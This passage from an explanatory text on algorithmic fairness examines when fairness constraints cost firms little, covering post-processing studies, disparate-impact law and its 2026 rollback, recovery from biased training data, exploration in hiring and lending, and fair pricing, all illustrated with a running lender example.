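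On the census data, resampling random forests narrowed the gap by about one percentage point compared with the average version and slightly increased the measure of utility. Resampling logistic regressions narrowed it by 1.7 points but reduced utility. On the German data, which had fewer records and a very small initial gap, there was no statistically significant improvement. Random variation in training therefore produces some fairer models, but in these tests the gains were small.

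### Adjusting decisions after training

Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes how the firm uses its scores, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested this on four problems in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects:

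- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings and other shared properties to inspect for serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador most likely to drop out.
- The fourth problem used public data from DonorsChoose, an American site where teachers raise money for their classrooms, to find 1,000 projects likely to go unfunded.

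The researchers measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches, so equal recall across groups is a form of equal opportunity. They measured performance by precision, the share of people selected who were in need. They set the group cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as a working programme would have to.

Before the adjustment, recall in the jail project was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the student project had a disparity as large as 250%. Separate cut-offs greatly reduced these disparities. In all four problems precision changed by no more than one percentage point, and the differences weren't statistically significant (p-values between 0.47 and 0.84). Precision could still have fallen slightly, and one percentage point of 10,000 students is 100 students, but that loss would be small compared with the reduction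 in disparities.

The improvement came from adjusting the cut-offs. In an initial test on the jail data, every model had a large gap before adjustment, so picking the fairest model would not have been enough. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that adjustment sacrificed little because places were scarce. When a programme selects only the highest-risk people, those just below the cut-off are often in need too, so some of them can replace people just above it with little loss. They expect larger losses where there are more places or where the model predicts much worse for one group. The lender is in a less favourable position because it has no fixed number of loans to give, and in the original example it reaches parity by adding loans that lose money.

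LinkedIn tested post-processing on its live Talent Search tool, which gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company made the list reflect the gender mix of everyone who matched the search. If 40% of matching candidates are women, at least 4 of the first 10 results and 10 of the first 25 must be women. The algorithm fills the list from the top. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, it takes that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't reached its maximum.

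For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn tested the adjusted rankings on a random half of its recruiters, in an experiment with hundreds of thousands of users. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted both stayed within 1% of their previous levels, with p-values above 0.5. LinkedIn then adopted the method for all recruiters worldwide. It had chosen post-processing partly because the adjustment works with any model and can run after other business rules have changed the list.

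This is better evidence about business utility than an accuracy test, because accepted messages are close to what LinkedIn's customers pay for. But accepted messages aren't hires, and on a large product an effect smaller than 1% could still be worth a lot of money. Reordering a list is also less drastic than approving different loans, since recruiters can keep scrolling and choose whom they like.

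Post-processing can also cause a large loss of utility. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's widely used ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to farm lending. The tool sets cut-offs for each group to meet a fairness constraint. The loss varied most within a single dataset, in which models predict whether law graduates will pass the bar exam.

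| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.329 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Random forest | 0.336 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.342 | 0.014 | 0.159 |

All three models reached nearly the same level of parity, but gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, lost almost 16 percentage points of accuracy while the random forest lost one. These losses can't be attributed to parity alone, because the tool also changed the objective from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on people who pass and people who fail. Most graduates pass, so a model can be very accurate while rarely predicting failure. Raising its balanced accuracy means predicting more failures, which can reduce ordinary accuracy even without a fairness constraint. Narla acknowledges that the study didn't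 separate the two effects.

The random forest's small loss of utility may also have a technical cause. The tool chose its cut-offs on the training records, and in two of the other datasets random forests fitted those records almost perfectly. When a model appears to make no mistakes, the tool is unlikely to move the cut-offs far. The comparison is still a good reason not to assume that equal fairness gains require equal losses of utility, but it's weak evidence that random forests can reach parity with little loss.

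On data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, the tool equalised predicted default rates across income groups by raising them in every group. Gradient boosting had predicted default for under 4% of borrowers. After the adjustment, it predicted default for about 40% in each group, twice the actual rate. A lender that declined everyone predicted to default would have achieved parity by turning away many borrowers who would have repaid.

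The tool was more useful where the original gap was large. Among 14 combinations of model and dataset with gaps above 20 percentage points, it narrowed the gap in 9, or in 13 when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. Among four combinations with gaps below 5 points, it widened the gap in three.

### How a tie can mislead

Two equally accurate models can earn a lender different profits, because a default costs the lender more than a repaid loan earns. Islam and colleagues found improvements in fairness that didn't reduce accuracy, but a firm would have to calculate their effect on profit before counting on them.

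A loss within the tolerance is still a cost, though a small one, so a firm that calls every such loss "free" has assumed part of its conclusion. A lender that accepts a 1% loss of profit gives up $450. If group B's lower band repays at 79%, that covers the losses on 90 loans and closes 9 points of the 30-point gap. If the band repays at 75%, it covers only 18 loans and closes less than 2 points. How much of the gap a given tolerance can close therefore depends on how many people are close to break-even.

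Searching through many models can also mislead the lender, because the model that looks fairest on one set of records may look that way by chance. With 1,000 test applicants per group, the measured approval gap has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the lender compared 100 models with the same true gap and independent measurement errors, the one with the smallest measured gap would look about 5 points fairer than it was. Models tested on the same people share much of their error, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller but not zero.

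Both searches through retrained models had this problem. In the search by Islam and colleagues, one network that had looked fairer on the development set was less fair on the COMPAS test records, with a gender gap of 24.4 points against 23.4 for the ordinary network. On the German credit data, the version that Laufer and colleagues selected from 100 had the smallest gap on new records less than 2% of the time, close to the rate for a random pick. Checking the chosen model once on data that played no part in the search, as Rodolfa and colleagues did with later periods, gives a less biased estimate of its fairness.

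The choice between near-equal models also affects what happens to individuals. To reach parity, the lender approves 300 of 700 applicants whom it can't tell apart. If it picked the 300 by lot twice, the two draws would agree about an applicant only about 51% of the time. The lender can't easily give the 400 people it declines a good reason for the decision.

Singh and Castillo examined this problem in RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they searched for models with similar accuracy and smaller differences in error rates between groups. The models they found agreed about individuals much more often than the theoretical worst case, so having many equally good models need not make most decisions arbitrary. When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk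 rating that any of them assigns.

That policy doesn't transfer easily to the lender. Approving everyone whom any tied rule would approve means approving all 700 people in the lower band. At a repayment rate of 80%, this doesn't reduce expected profit, but it approves 100% of group B and only 60% of group A. Still, the choice between tied models is arbitrary even without a search for fairness. A firm that never looks for alternatives keeps whichever model its random seed produced, and it may not realise that it has made an arbitrary choice.

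### Less discriminatory alternatives in American law

In a disparate-impact case, a plaintiff can defeat the business-necessity defence by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another way of deciding that serves the firm's goals equally well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argued that multiplicity makes such alternatives available in nearly all cases, and that businesses should therefore have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find them.

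The search method also has legal consequences. Disparate-treatment law, a separate branch of discrimination law, covers decisions that explicitly take a protected characteristic into account, so group-specific cut-offs like those in the public-policy projects could expose a lender or employer to a claim. Retraining a model many times avoids explicitly using the characteristic in the final decisions, but it may also achieve less, as it did in the census tests.

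Laufer and colleagues worked out what a court could reasonably demand of a search. They proved that if no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. For example, a rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the firm's old records and everybody in its newer ones. It would look ideal by both measures but be useless for lending. A court therefore has to consider more than measured results, including how an alternative would perform on future applicants and whether it is unreasonable, for instance because it is far more complex than the firm's own model.

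A firm might also argue that a fairer rule is mathematically impossible because people in one group repay more often than people in the other. Laufer and colleagues measured utility as the share of future repayers approved minus $\lambda$ times the share of future defaulters approved, where $\lambda$ reflects how costly defaults are. They showed that a rule with equal selection rates can match the firm's current utility exactly when that utility is no higher than

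$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2).$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and $BR_1$ and $BR_2$ are the groups' repayment rates. Group 1 has the higher repayment rate.

The original lender, whose lower band in group B repays at 75%, shows the limits of this result. In total, 795 people in group B and 780 in group A would repay. With perfect foresight, the lender would approve exactly those people and earn $157,500. If it turned away 15 of the repayers in group B, it would have parity and still earn $156,000, which is $U^*$ in dollars. The lender actually earns $45,000, which is below that threshold, so some rule with parity must earn at least as much. Yet parity cost this lender $7,500. Both results are correct because the theorem allows a rule that picks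 out individual repayers, and the lender can't identify them. To get closer to that rule, the lender would need better information about applicants.

So the theorem refutes the claim that different repayment rates alone rule out an alternative with no loss of utility. Laufer and colleagues point out that it doesn't show the firm could have built one.

They also considered the objection that searching is too hard. Deciding whether any less discriminatory rule has the same utility is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows everything about its population, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But they also gave an efficient way to get as close as desired to the least discriminatory rule. If the law requires only significant improvements, computational difficulty is a poor excuse for not searching. They also warned against punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later proved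 fairer, since a firm searching in good faith will often reject such models.

During 2026 federal agencies removed much of the pressure on lenders to search for less discriminatory models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect on 21 July and ended the bureau's use of disparate impact in lending. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the deleted standard back to 1977 and links the change to an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

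The bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's legal guide, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will agree. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such suit.

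Disparate impact has a firmer legal basis in hiring, because Congress wrote it and the less discriminatory alternative into Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, in 1991. An agency can stop enforcing that provision but can't repeal it, and workers can still sue. States can also act on their own. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying that federal and state civil rights protections in lending, employment and other fields remain enforceable. A lender that ignores a fairer, equally profitable model now has less to fear from federal regulators, but a state could still investigate it or a private party could sue.

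## When the data misrepresent the people decided about: the sampling assumption

The lender estimates from past approvals that group B's lower band repays 75% of the time. Suppose those records are misleading, and the band as a whole would repay 85% of the time. A loan to someone in the band would then earn $25 on average instead of losing $25, so the extra approvals that the lender counts as a cost would be a gain.

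| Rule | Loans to B's lower band | Profit the lender expects | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, old estimate | 0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Demographic parity, old estimate | 300 | $37,500 | $52,500 |
| Equal opportunity, old estimate | 374 | $35,650 | $54,350 |
| No constraint, correct estimate | 700 | $62,500 | $62,500 |

Parity raises the lender's profit by $7,500, although the lender's own figures show a $7,500 loss. The identity splits the change in utility into two brackets. One is the change in the optimised objective, which is still −$7,500. The other is $15,000, because each of the 300 extra loans is worth $50 more than the lender thinks.

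Correcting the estimate earns the lender more than either constraint does. The lender then approves all 700 people in the band and makes $62,500. Parity now costs money again, $10,000 in this case, because the cheapest way to equalise the approval rates is to turn away 400 profitable applicants in group B. A constraint can therefore recover some of the profit lost to bad data, but correcting the data can recover more, and the constraint may then reduce profit as usual.

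The error could also be in the other direction. If the band would repay only 65% of the time, each loan to it would lose $75, and parity would cut profit to $22,500. So the lender needs to know the direction of the bias in its records, not just that the bias exists.

### Missing records, missing outcomes and small samples

Under-representation means that some kinds of people appear in the records less often than they should. Say the lender once made 1,000 loans to people in the band, and 850 of them repaid. It later deleted the files of 400 customers who had repaid and closed their accounts, but kept every defaulter's file for debt collection. Of the 600 files left, 450 show repayment, a rate of 75%. If the lender had lost the same share of both kinds of file, the rate would still be 85%, but based on fewer loans. Losing files for reasons unrelated to repayment can still do harm if the lender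 fits one simple model to both groups, because the model then mostly reflects the larger group.

With selective labels, the lender has a file on every applicant but sees repayment only for those it approved. Suppose its loan officers used to approve a tenth of the band, mostly customers of one broker, and these people repaid 75% of the time. The other nine-tenths would have repaid about 86% of the time, but they never got loans, so the records understate how well they would repay. If the officers were instead good judges of character and approved the most reliable people in the band, the records would overstate how well the rest would repay.

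Small samples cause errors even when they are drawn fairly. If the lender has 20 past loans from a band whose borrowers repay 85% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that 15 or fewer of those loans were repaid. The estimated repayment rate would then be 75% or lower, which is below the 80% break-even point, and the lender would decline all 700 applicants. With 200 past loans, the chance of an estimate below break-even is about 2%.

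Whatever the cause of the mistake, the estimated optimum includes none of the 700 loans to the band that the true optimum includes, so the lender loses $17,500. A lender that is too optimistic about a group approves its members, sees them default and revises its estimate, but one that is too pessimistic stops lending to the group and gets no new evidence. Pessimistic errors therefore tend to last longer, which is one reason to expect that a constraint requiring more approvals will sometimes reveal profitable loans.

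### An equal-opportunity constraint that undoes the bias

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that under certain conditions a fairness constraint removes all the damage from biased records. Their model starts from the most accurate possible rule, which may use different criteria for groups A and B but accepts the same share of each. We call the people it accepts "promising". Each person's true outcome contradicts the rule with probability $\eta$, which is below one half and the same for everyone. The two groups therefore have equal true rates of success.

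Group A's records are accurate. Group B makes up a share $r$ of the population, and two kinds of bias affect its records:

- **Under-representation bias:** the record of a success in group B survives with probability $\beta_{POS}$, and the record of a failure with probability $\beta_{NEG}$.
- **Labelling bias:** each surviving success then appears as a failure with probability $\nu$. A prejudiced manager who gave good candidates bad scores would produce records like this.

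Suppose group A has 1,800 people and group B has 600, so $r$ is a quarter. Half of each group is promising, and $\eta$ is one third. In group B, 200 of the 300 promising people succeed, as do 100 of the 300 others. If three-quarters of group B's successes are missing from the records, that leaves 50 successes and 100 failures among the promising people, and 25 successes and 200 failures among the rest. Recorded failures now outnumber recorded successes even among the promising people, so a training procedure that minimises mistakes on the recorded data rejects everyone in group B.

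| Rule | Mistakes on the records | True mistakes | Equal opportunity on the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the promising people in both groups | 725 | 800 | Yes |
| Accept the promising people in A, reject all of B | 675 | 900 | No |
| Reject everyone | 975 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 1,200 | 1,200 | Yes |

Rejecting all of group B produces fewer recorded mistakes than the best rule (675 against 725) but 100 more actual mistakes. It also violates equal opportunity, since the firm would accept two-thirds of group A's successes and none of group B's. Under the constraint, a firm that rejected all of B would also have to reject all of A, which would add too many mistakes on A's plentiful and accurate records. The firm therefore ends up with the best rule without learning how its data were biased.

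The general proof has four steps:

1. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records. The bias removes or relabels group B's successes without regard to whether the person was promising, so the share of recorded successes that the rule accepts stays the same. In the example it is 600 of 900 in group A and 50 of 75 in group B.
2. Another rule can depart from the best one by rejecting promising people, by accepting unpromising people, or both. If it does both within a group, the firm can shrink the two departures together, in a ratio that leaves the acceptance rate among successes unchanged. This always reduces the recorded mistakes, so the firm need only consider rules that depart in one direction.
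3. For these rules, equal opportunity forces the departure to have the same direction and size in both groups.
4. The number of recorded mistakes changes in a straight line as this departure grows. The lowest number must therefore be at an end of the line, which means that the winner is the best rule, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone.

What remains is to make sure that the best rule wins. It has fewer recorded mistakes than rejecting everyone when

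$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{NEG}\big] > 0,$$

and fewer than accepting everyone when

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{NEG} - \eta\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)\big] > 0.$$

In both inequalities, the part with $(1-r)$ represents the evidence from group A's accurate records, and the part with $r$ the evidence from group B's distorted ones. Group A has to be large enough, and outcomes predictable enough, for the accurate evidence to outweigh the distorted evidence. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below one third, both inequalities hold however many of B's successes are missing or mislabelled, as long as some are still recorded correctly. If group B is half the population, $\eta$ is 0.4 and nearly all of B's successes are missing, the upper inequality fails. The constrained firm then rejects everyone, which is worse than no constraint.

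Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalized odds also recovers the best rule when successes are missing but not mislabelled. It fails under labelling bias because the best rule appears to have wrongly accepted the mislabelled successes, which occur only in group B. Reweighting gives group B's recorded successes extra weight until the groups' success rates match. It handles either kind of bias alone but can fail when both occur. Blum and Stangl give an example in which half of B's successes are mislabelled and two-thirds of its failures are missing. The two distortions cancel out in the overall success rate, so reweighting changes nothing, and half of B's successes remain labelled as failures.

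Demographic parity fails if the firm measures acceptance rates on the biased records. In the worked example, the best rule accepts 50% of group A's records but only 40% of group B's, because so many of B's promising people are missing from the records. Demographic parity requires equal rates, so it rules out the best rule.

The theorem assumes that the firm wants accuracy, has unlimited data and faces two groups with the same true rate of success. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal success rates won't be realistic everywhere, but they point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest them at very different rates. The lender meets none of these conditions. It wants profit rather than accuracy, and if B's lower band repays 85% of the time, 78% of group A and 86.5% of group B would repay. Equal opportunity still raises the lender's profit to $54,350, but that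 is over $8,000 less than it would earn with the correct estimate.

### How much bias a constraint can absorb

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, explain the same result in terms of cut-offs. If $q$ is the true probability that someone in group B will succeed, the biased records suggest a probability of

$$\tilde q = \frac{(1-\nu)\,q}{q + c(1-q)}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta_{NEG}}{\beta_{POS}}.$$

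For the lender that deleted 400 of its 850 repaid files, $c$ is about 1.89 and $\nu$ is zero, so a true rate of 85% appears as 75%. Under the formula, the bias makes everyone in group B look less likely to succeed than they are but doesn't change their ranking within the group. This is equivalent to setting the group's cut-off too high. Fairness constraints shift group cut-offs, so they are well suited to correcting this error.

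Demographic parity also fares better under this approach. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which parity recovers the best rule, and those conditions hold in the worked example with 2,400 people. This is consistent with parity's earlier failure, because their conditions correspond to measuring acceptance rates over the whole population instead of over the surviving records. A lender can do this easily, since it knows who applied even when it doesn't know who would have repaid. To measure equal opportunity, it would also need repayment outcomes.

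They also relax the assumption that everyone's outcome is equally unpredictable. If $\eta$ varies from person to person, the inequalities still guarantee recovery as long as the groups' success rates remain equal and the largest $\eta$ satisfies the inequalities. Many real populations include people whose chances are close to even, so $\eta$ has no upper limit below one half. In such cases, they compare the constrained rule with an ideal rule that may decline to predict when the odds are too close to even. If the ideal rule satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides about, the constrained rule makes the same decisions about them.

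Their most general result covers any population and any set of models, but it needs the best model to be robust. A model is $\varepsilon$-robust if it remains the most accurate one after any small distortion of people's chances of success, of the same general form as the formula above, with coefficients that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ from those that would leave the chances unchanged. The best model must also satisfy equal opportunity on the true data. Recovery then requires

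$$(1-\varepsilon)\beta_{NEG} \le \beta_{POS} \le (1+\varepsilon)\beta_{NEG},$$

along with two inequalities that limit the mislabelling. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, group B is a fifth of the population and no records are missing. The theorem then allows up to a quarter of B's successes to appear as failures.

The theorem allows much less loss when records of successes and failures disappear at different rates. The firm may lose 90% of group B's records, but it must lose nearly the same share of successes as of failures. The lender's repaid files survived at only 53% of the rate of its default files, so its best model would have to be robust with $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.47. That is implausible for a lender with many applicants near the break-even point, where a slight change in the estimates reverses the decision. The theorem is therefore least useful to the firms for which a fairness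 constraint changes the most decisions.

Recurring bias is harder still to undo. Sharma and Deshpande show that when the same filter removes some of group B's failures in every round of data, no equal-opportunity constraint can keep recovering the best rule indefinitely. For example, if group B is a quarter of the population, $\eta$ is 0.2 and the filter removes a tenth of those failures each round, recovery is impossible after 13 rounds.

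### What exploration reveals about the people a firm turns away

A fairness constraint works with the outcome data a firm already has. A firm can also explore, by accepting some people partly to find out how they turn out. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied this choice in *Hiring as Exploration*, at a Fortune 500 company choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the firm's recruiters with two algorithms that evaluated the same applications.

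The supervised algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm ranked applicants by the top of the plausible range for that chance. If two applicants both had a predicted chance of 20%, but one had a range of 18% to 22% and the other 10% to 30%, the exploring algorithm would pick the second. Both algorithms added the results of their interviews to their training data, but only the exploring one took the value of learning into account when it chose.

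| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Supervised algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Li and colleagues gave the exploring algorithm no diversity target. It chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because the records contained few people like them, which made its predictions about them less certain. Even without information on race, ethnicity or gender, it chose more of them than the recruiters did. It also found better candidates than a supervised algorithm with a quota for each group, which again suggests that learning can help more than a constraint.

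The exploring algorithm improved both hiring and representation compared with the recruiters, so the firm's existing practice was well inside the Pareto frontier. A firm that already used the supervised algorithm would have to give up five percentage points of its hiring rate to interview nearly six times the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. Exploration may recover some of that loss through better decisions later, but these figures don't show that it recovers all of it.

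The hiring rates are also estimates, because nobody knows whether applicants who never got an interview would have been hired. To deal with this problem of selective labels, Li and colleagues looked at the applicants who did get interviews. Those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' own preferences had almost no relation to hiring. The researchers also estimated rates for all applicants by giving more weight to interviewed people who resembled those the firm usually rejected. The table shows these estimates, which are valid only if recruiters didn't select on anything missing from the data.

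To check that, they used the firm's random assignment of applications to screeners. The applicants whom strict screeners passed did no better than those whom lenient ones passed, so the screeners don't seem to have been spotting hidden talent. Among applicants whose interview depended on which screener they got, those whom the exploring algorithm rated highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This is the strongest part of the evidence, although being hired is only a proxy for doing the job well.

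A firm can learn from the applicants it rejects even when it doesn't observe their outcomes. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) introduces FairAll, a method that trains on everyone's characteristics, including those of rejected applicants. FairAll learns a compressed description of each person that is meant to contain no information about their group, and bases its decisions on that description. It also gives everyone some chance of acceptance, so it keeps collecting outcomes for people it would otherwise reject.

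They compared it across 200 rounds of decisions with two versions of an older exploring method that learns only from accepted people. One version had a penalty for unequal acceptance rates and the other did not. The datasets covered reoffending (COMPAS), credit and American medical care. The table gives the average utility each method accumulated per decision, multiplied by 100, and the average gap in acceptance rates in percentage points.

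| Method | Reoffending: utility (gap) | Credit: utility (gap) | Medical care: utility (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, no fairness penalty | 4.6 (14.6) | 20.4 (10.8) | 7.6 (19.1) |
| Older method, fairness penalty | 3.6 (10.8) | 19.4 (10.2) | 6.8 (11.0) |
| FairAll | 6.2 (10.4) | 20.3 (8.2) | 8.0 (10.1) |

FairAll was fairer than the unpenalised method on all three datasets and about as profitable or more so. But adding only the fairness penalty to the older method lowered average utility every time. The extra utility seems to have come from the unused data on rejected people and a better way of learning from them, not from the constraint. Rateike and colleagues also used simulated admissions data in which grades were a biased proxy for potential. FairAll seemed to lose utility when they measured utility by grades, but it did about as well as the unpenalised method when they measured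 utility by true potential. Their simulation gave the groups equal potential, and the method may mislead a firm where that isn't true.

Exploration can also be expensive. A bank that lends freely in order to learn may lose a great deal of money in the first few years. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit the damage by capping the share of approved people who fail. Their method separates the kinds of applicant for which the firm has seen enough outcomes from the kinds for which it hasn't. It selects from the familiar kinds as usual and then adds unfamiliar ones up to a safe number. If the cap is $\alpha$ and the failure rate among $n$ familiar people is at most $\alpha_0$, the safe number is

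$$n \times \frac{\alpha - \alpha_0}{1-\alpha}.$$

The lender's 900 loans to the 90% bands have an expected default rate of 10%. With a cap of 15%, it could make 52 experimental loans and stay within the cap even if all of them defaulted. In that case, its profit would fall to $24,200.

Keswani and colleagues tested this on census data from California, using high income as a stand-in for creditworthiness. A good decision earned $200 and a bad one lost $500. Their method made an average of $71,500 per round without fairness constraints, $74,700 when it explored under-represented groups more often, and $74,100 when it also required similar acceptance rates among familiar applicants. The standard errors were about $12,000, so these differences don't show that fairness raised revenue, but there is also no sign of a large cost. FairAll lost an average of $17,200 per round on the same data, because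 in the early rounds it approved too many people who failed.

### Fairness as a restraint on noisy estimates

In pricing, a firm has to estimate how much demand falls when the price rises, and a noisy estimate leads to the wrong price. Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, studied a seller with two groups of customers, each with expected demand

$$d_g = a_g + b_g p_g.$$

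Here $p_g$ is the price that group $g$ pays, $a_g$ is the size of its market and $b_g$ is a negative number that measures its sensitivity to price. If a unit costs $c$ to supply, the most profitable price is

$$p_g^* = -\frac{a_g}{2b_g} + \frac{c}{2}.$$

The seller doesn't know $b_g$ and has to estimate it from past sales. If it underestimates how sensitive a group is, it charges that group too much.

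A price cap can correct this. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that a cap can raise both profit and consumer surplus (the amount by which buyers value a product above its price). This holds when the seller would otherwise charge the higher-priced group more than its true optimal price, and that optimal price is still above what the other group pays. In one of their examples, supply costs nothing, $a_1$ is 1 and $b_1$ is −0.25, so group 1's optimal price is 2. The seller estimates $b_1$ as −0.232, so it charges 2.16. A cap of 2 raises the profit from group 1 by about 0.6% and its consumer surplus by about 18%. Profit rises little because it changes very little near its peak, while buyers benefit from a lower price at any starting point. A cap much below 2 would reduce profit.

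A seller can also aim for equal prices, either by estimating demand as accurately as possible and then setting prices under a fairness constraint, or by putting the constraint into the estimation and then setting whatever prices look most profitable. If the estimates were perfect, constraining the prices would cost less profit than constraining the estimation. When the estimates are noisy, a constraint during estimation can act as a regulariser and reduce overfitting, as the fairness penalty did for Islam and colleagues.

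Elmachtoub and colleagues work out when this pays for small steps towards equal prices. In the simplest case, the two markets are the same size and past prices were similar on average (strictly, the averages of their squares are equal). Constraining the estimation then leads to lower prices for both groups than constraining the pricing does. It also earns more if the seller has underestimated price sensitivity on balance:

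$$\frac{b_0}{\hat b_0} + \frac{b_1}{\hat b_1} > 2,$$

where $\hat b_0$ and $\hat b_1$ are the unconstrained estimates. If the sum is below 2, the seller's prices are already too low on balance, and constraining the estimation earns less. The constraint helps only when it pushes prices in the opposite direction to the error. This result compares two ways of being fair, so it doesn't show that either beats having no constraint.

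They then turned to a Swedish survey that had asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis at a randomly chosen price. They used the answers of 1,151 unvaccinated people, split into low-income and high-income groups at 20,000 kronor. To know the true demand, they replaced these answers with ones simulated from a demand model. The table shows some of their results as percentages of the figures without a fairness rule. A strength of 100% means full equality or, for the price cap, a cap set at the lowest price that anyone would have paid without it.

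| Fairness rule | Strength | Stage | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | 20% | Estimation | 100.01 | 101.88 |
| Price cap | 40% | Pricing | 100.01 | 100.03 |
| Price cap | 100% | Estimation | 87.48 | 155.82 |
| Equal average prices | 40% | Estimation | 99.35 | 111.39 |
| Equal average prices | 40% | Pricing | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Equal average demand | 40% | Estimation | 89.15 | 57.37 |
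| Equal prediction error | 20% | Estimation | 100.11 | 95.04 |

The setting that raised profit the most, by 0.11%, also reduced consumer surplus by about 5%. A mild price cap helped both the firm and consumers, but raised profit by only 0.01%. Many of the other settings reduced profit, some severely. The vaccine case supports the claim that fairness can cost a firm almost nothing here, but gives little reason to think a firm could make money by adopting it.

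Equal prediction error across groups is a common goal in machine learning. A seller can't easily improve its predictions for the group that is harder to predict, so it equalises the errors by making its estimate for the easier group worse. It can overstate that group's sensitivity to price, which lowers prices, or understate it, which raises them. Both options may fit the constraint equally well, so whether consumers gain or lose may depend on which solution the software returns.

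### How a firm can test its records

For each group and band, the lender can first compare the number of people who applied with the number whose repayment it has observed. Lending to a band with 700 applicants a year and 20 known outcomes could produce a large profit or a large loss. The lender can put a confidence interval around the estimated repayment rate and see whether the interval includes the break-even point. It should also check whether it is as likely to have kept files on repaid loans as on defaults.

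A low recorded repayment rate may reflect biased records or a real difference between groups, and counting records can't show which. A lender that reweights the data until the groups match is assuming the records are biased. To find out, it needs outcomes for people it would normally decline.

The lender may already have some. If it assigned applications to loan officers at random, it can use differences in their strictness, as Li and colleagues did with the screeners. Suppose two officers each handled 1,000 applicants from the band. The strict one approved 100, of whom 75 repaid. The lenient one approved 400, of whom 330 repaid. If the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did, the extra 300 loans produced 255 repayments, a rate of 85%. The lender would then know it could profitably approve people like these, though it still wouldn't know about the 600 whom neither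 officer would have approved.

Otherwise the lender can run a lottery, approving 100 randomly chosen people from the band for one year. If the 75% estimate is right, the test costs about $2,500. If the true rate is 85%, the test earns $2,500, and approving the whole band afterwards adds $17,500 a year. A sample of 100 can mislead. A band that repays at 75% would reach 80% in the sample about 15% of the time, and one that repays at 85% would fall short of 80% about 7% of the time. If 75% and 85% are the only possible rates and the lender counts just one later year of lending, the test is worthwhile when the lender sees at least a 21% chance that the true rate is 85%. The parity constraint amounts to a larger version of the same test, with 300 loans a year, as long as the lender picks the 300 by lot and uses the results to update its estimate.

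## When the objective is not what the business wants: the measurement assumption

A lottery helps the lender only if the lender records the results correctly. Suppose it makes 100 test loans to group B's lower band, where many people do seasonal work and have irregular incomes. Of these borrowers, 75 pay on time, 8 pay late but in full, and 17 default. The lender's software marks a loan as a default once a payment is 60 days overdue, and nobody removes the mark when the money arrives. The test therefore shows a repayment rate of 75%, the same as in the old records, although the true rate is 83%. More test loans would make the lender more confident in the wrong figure.

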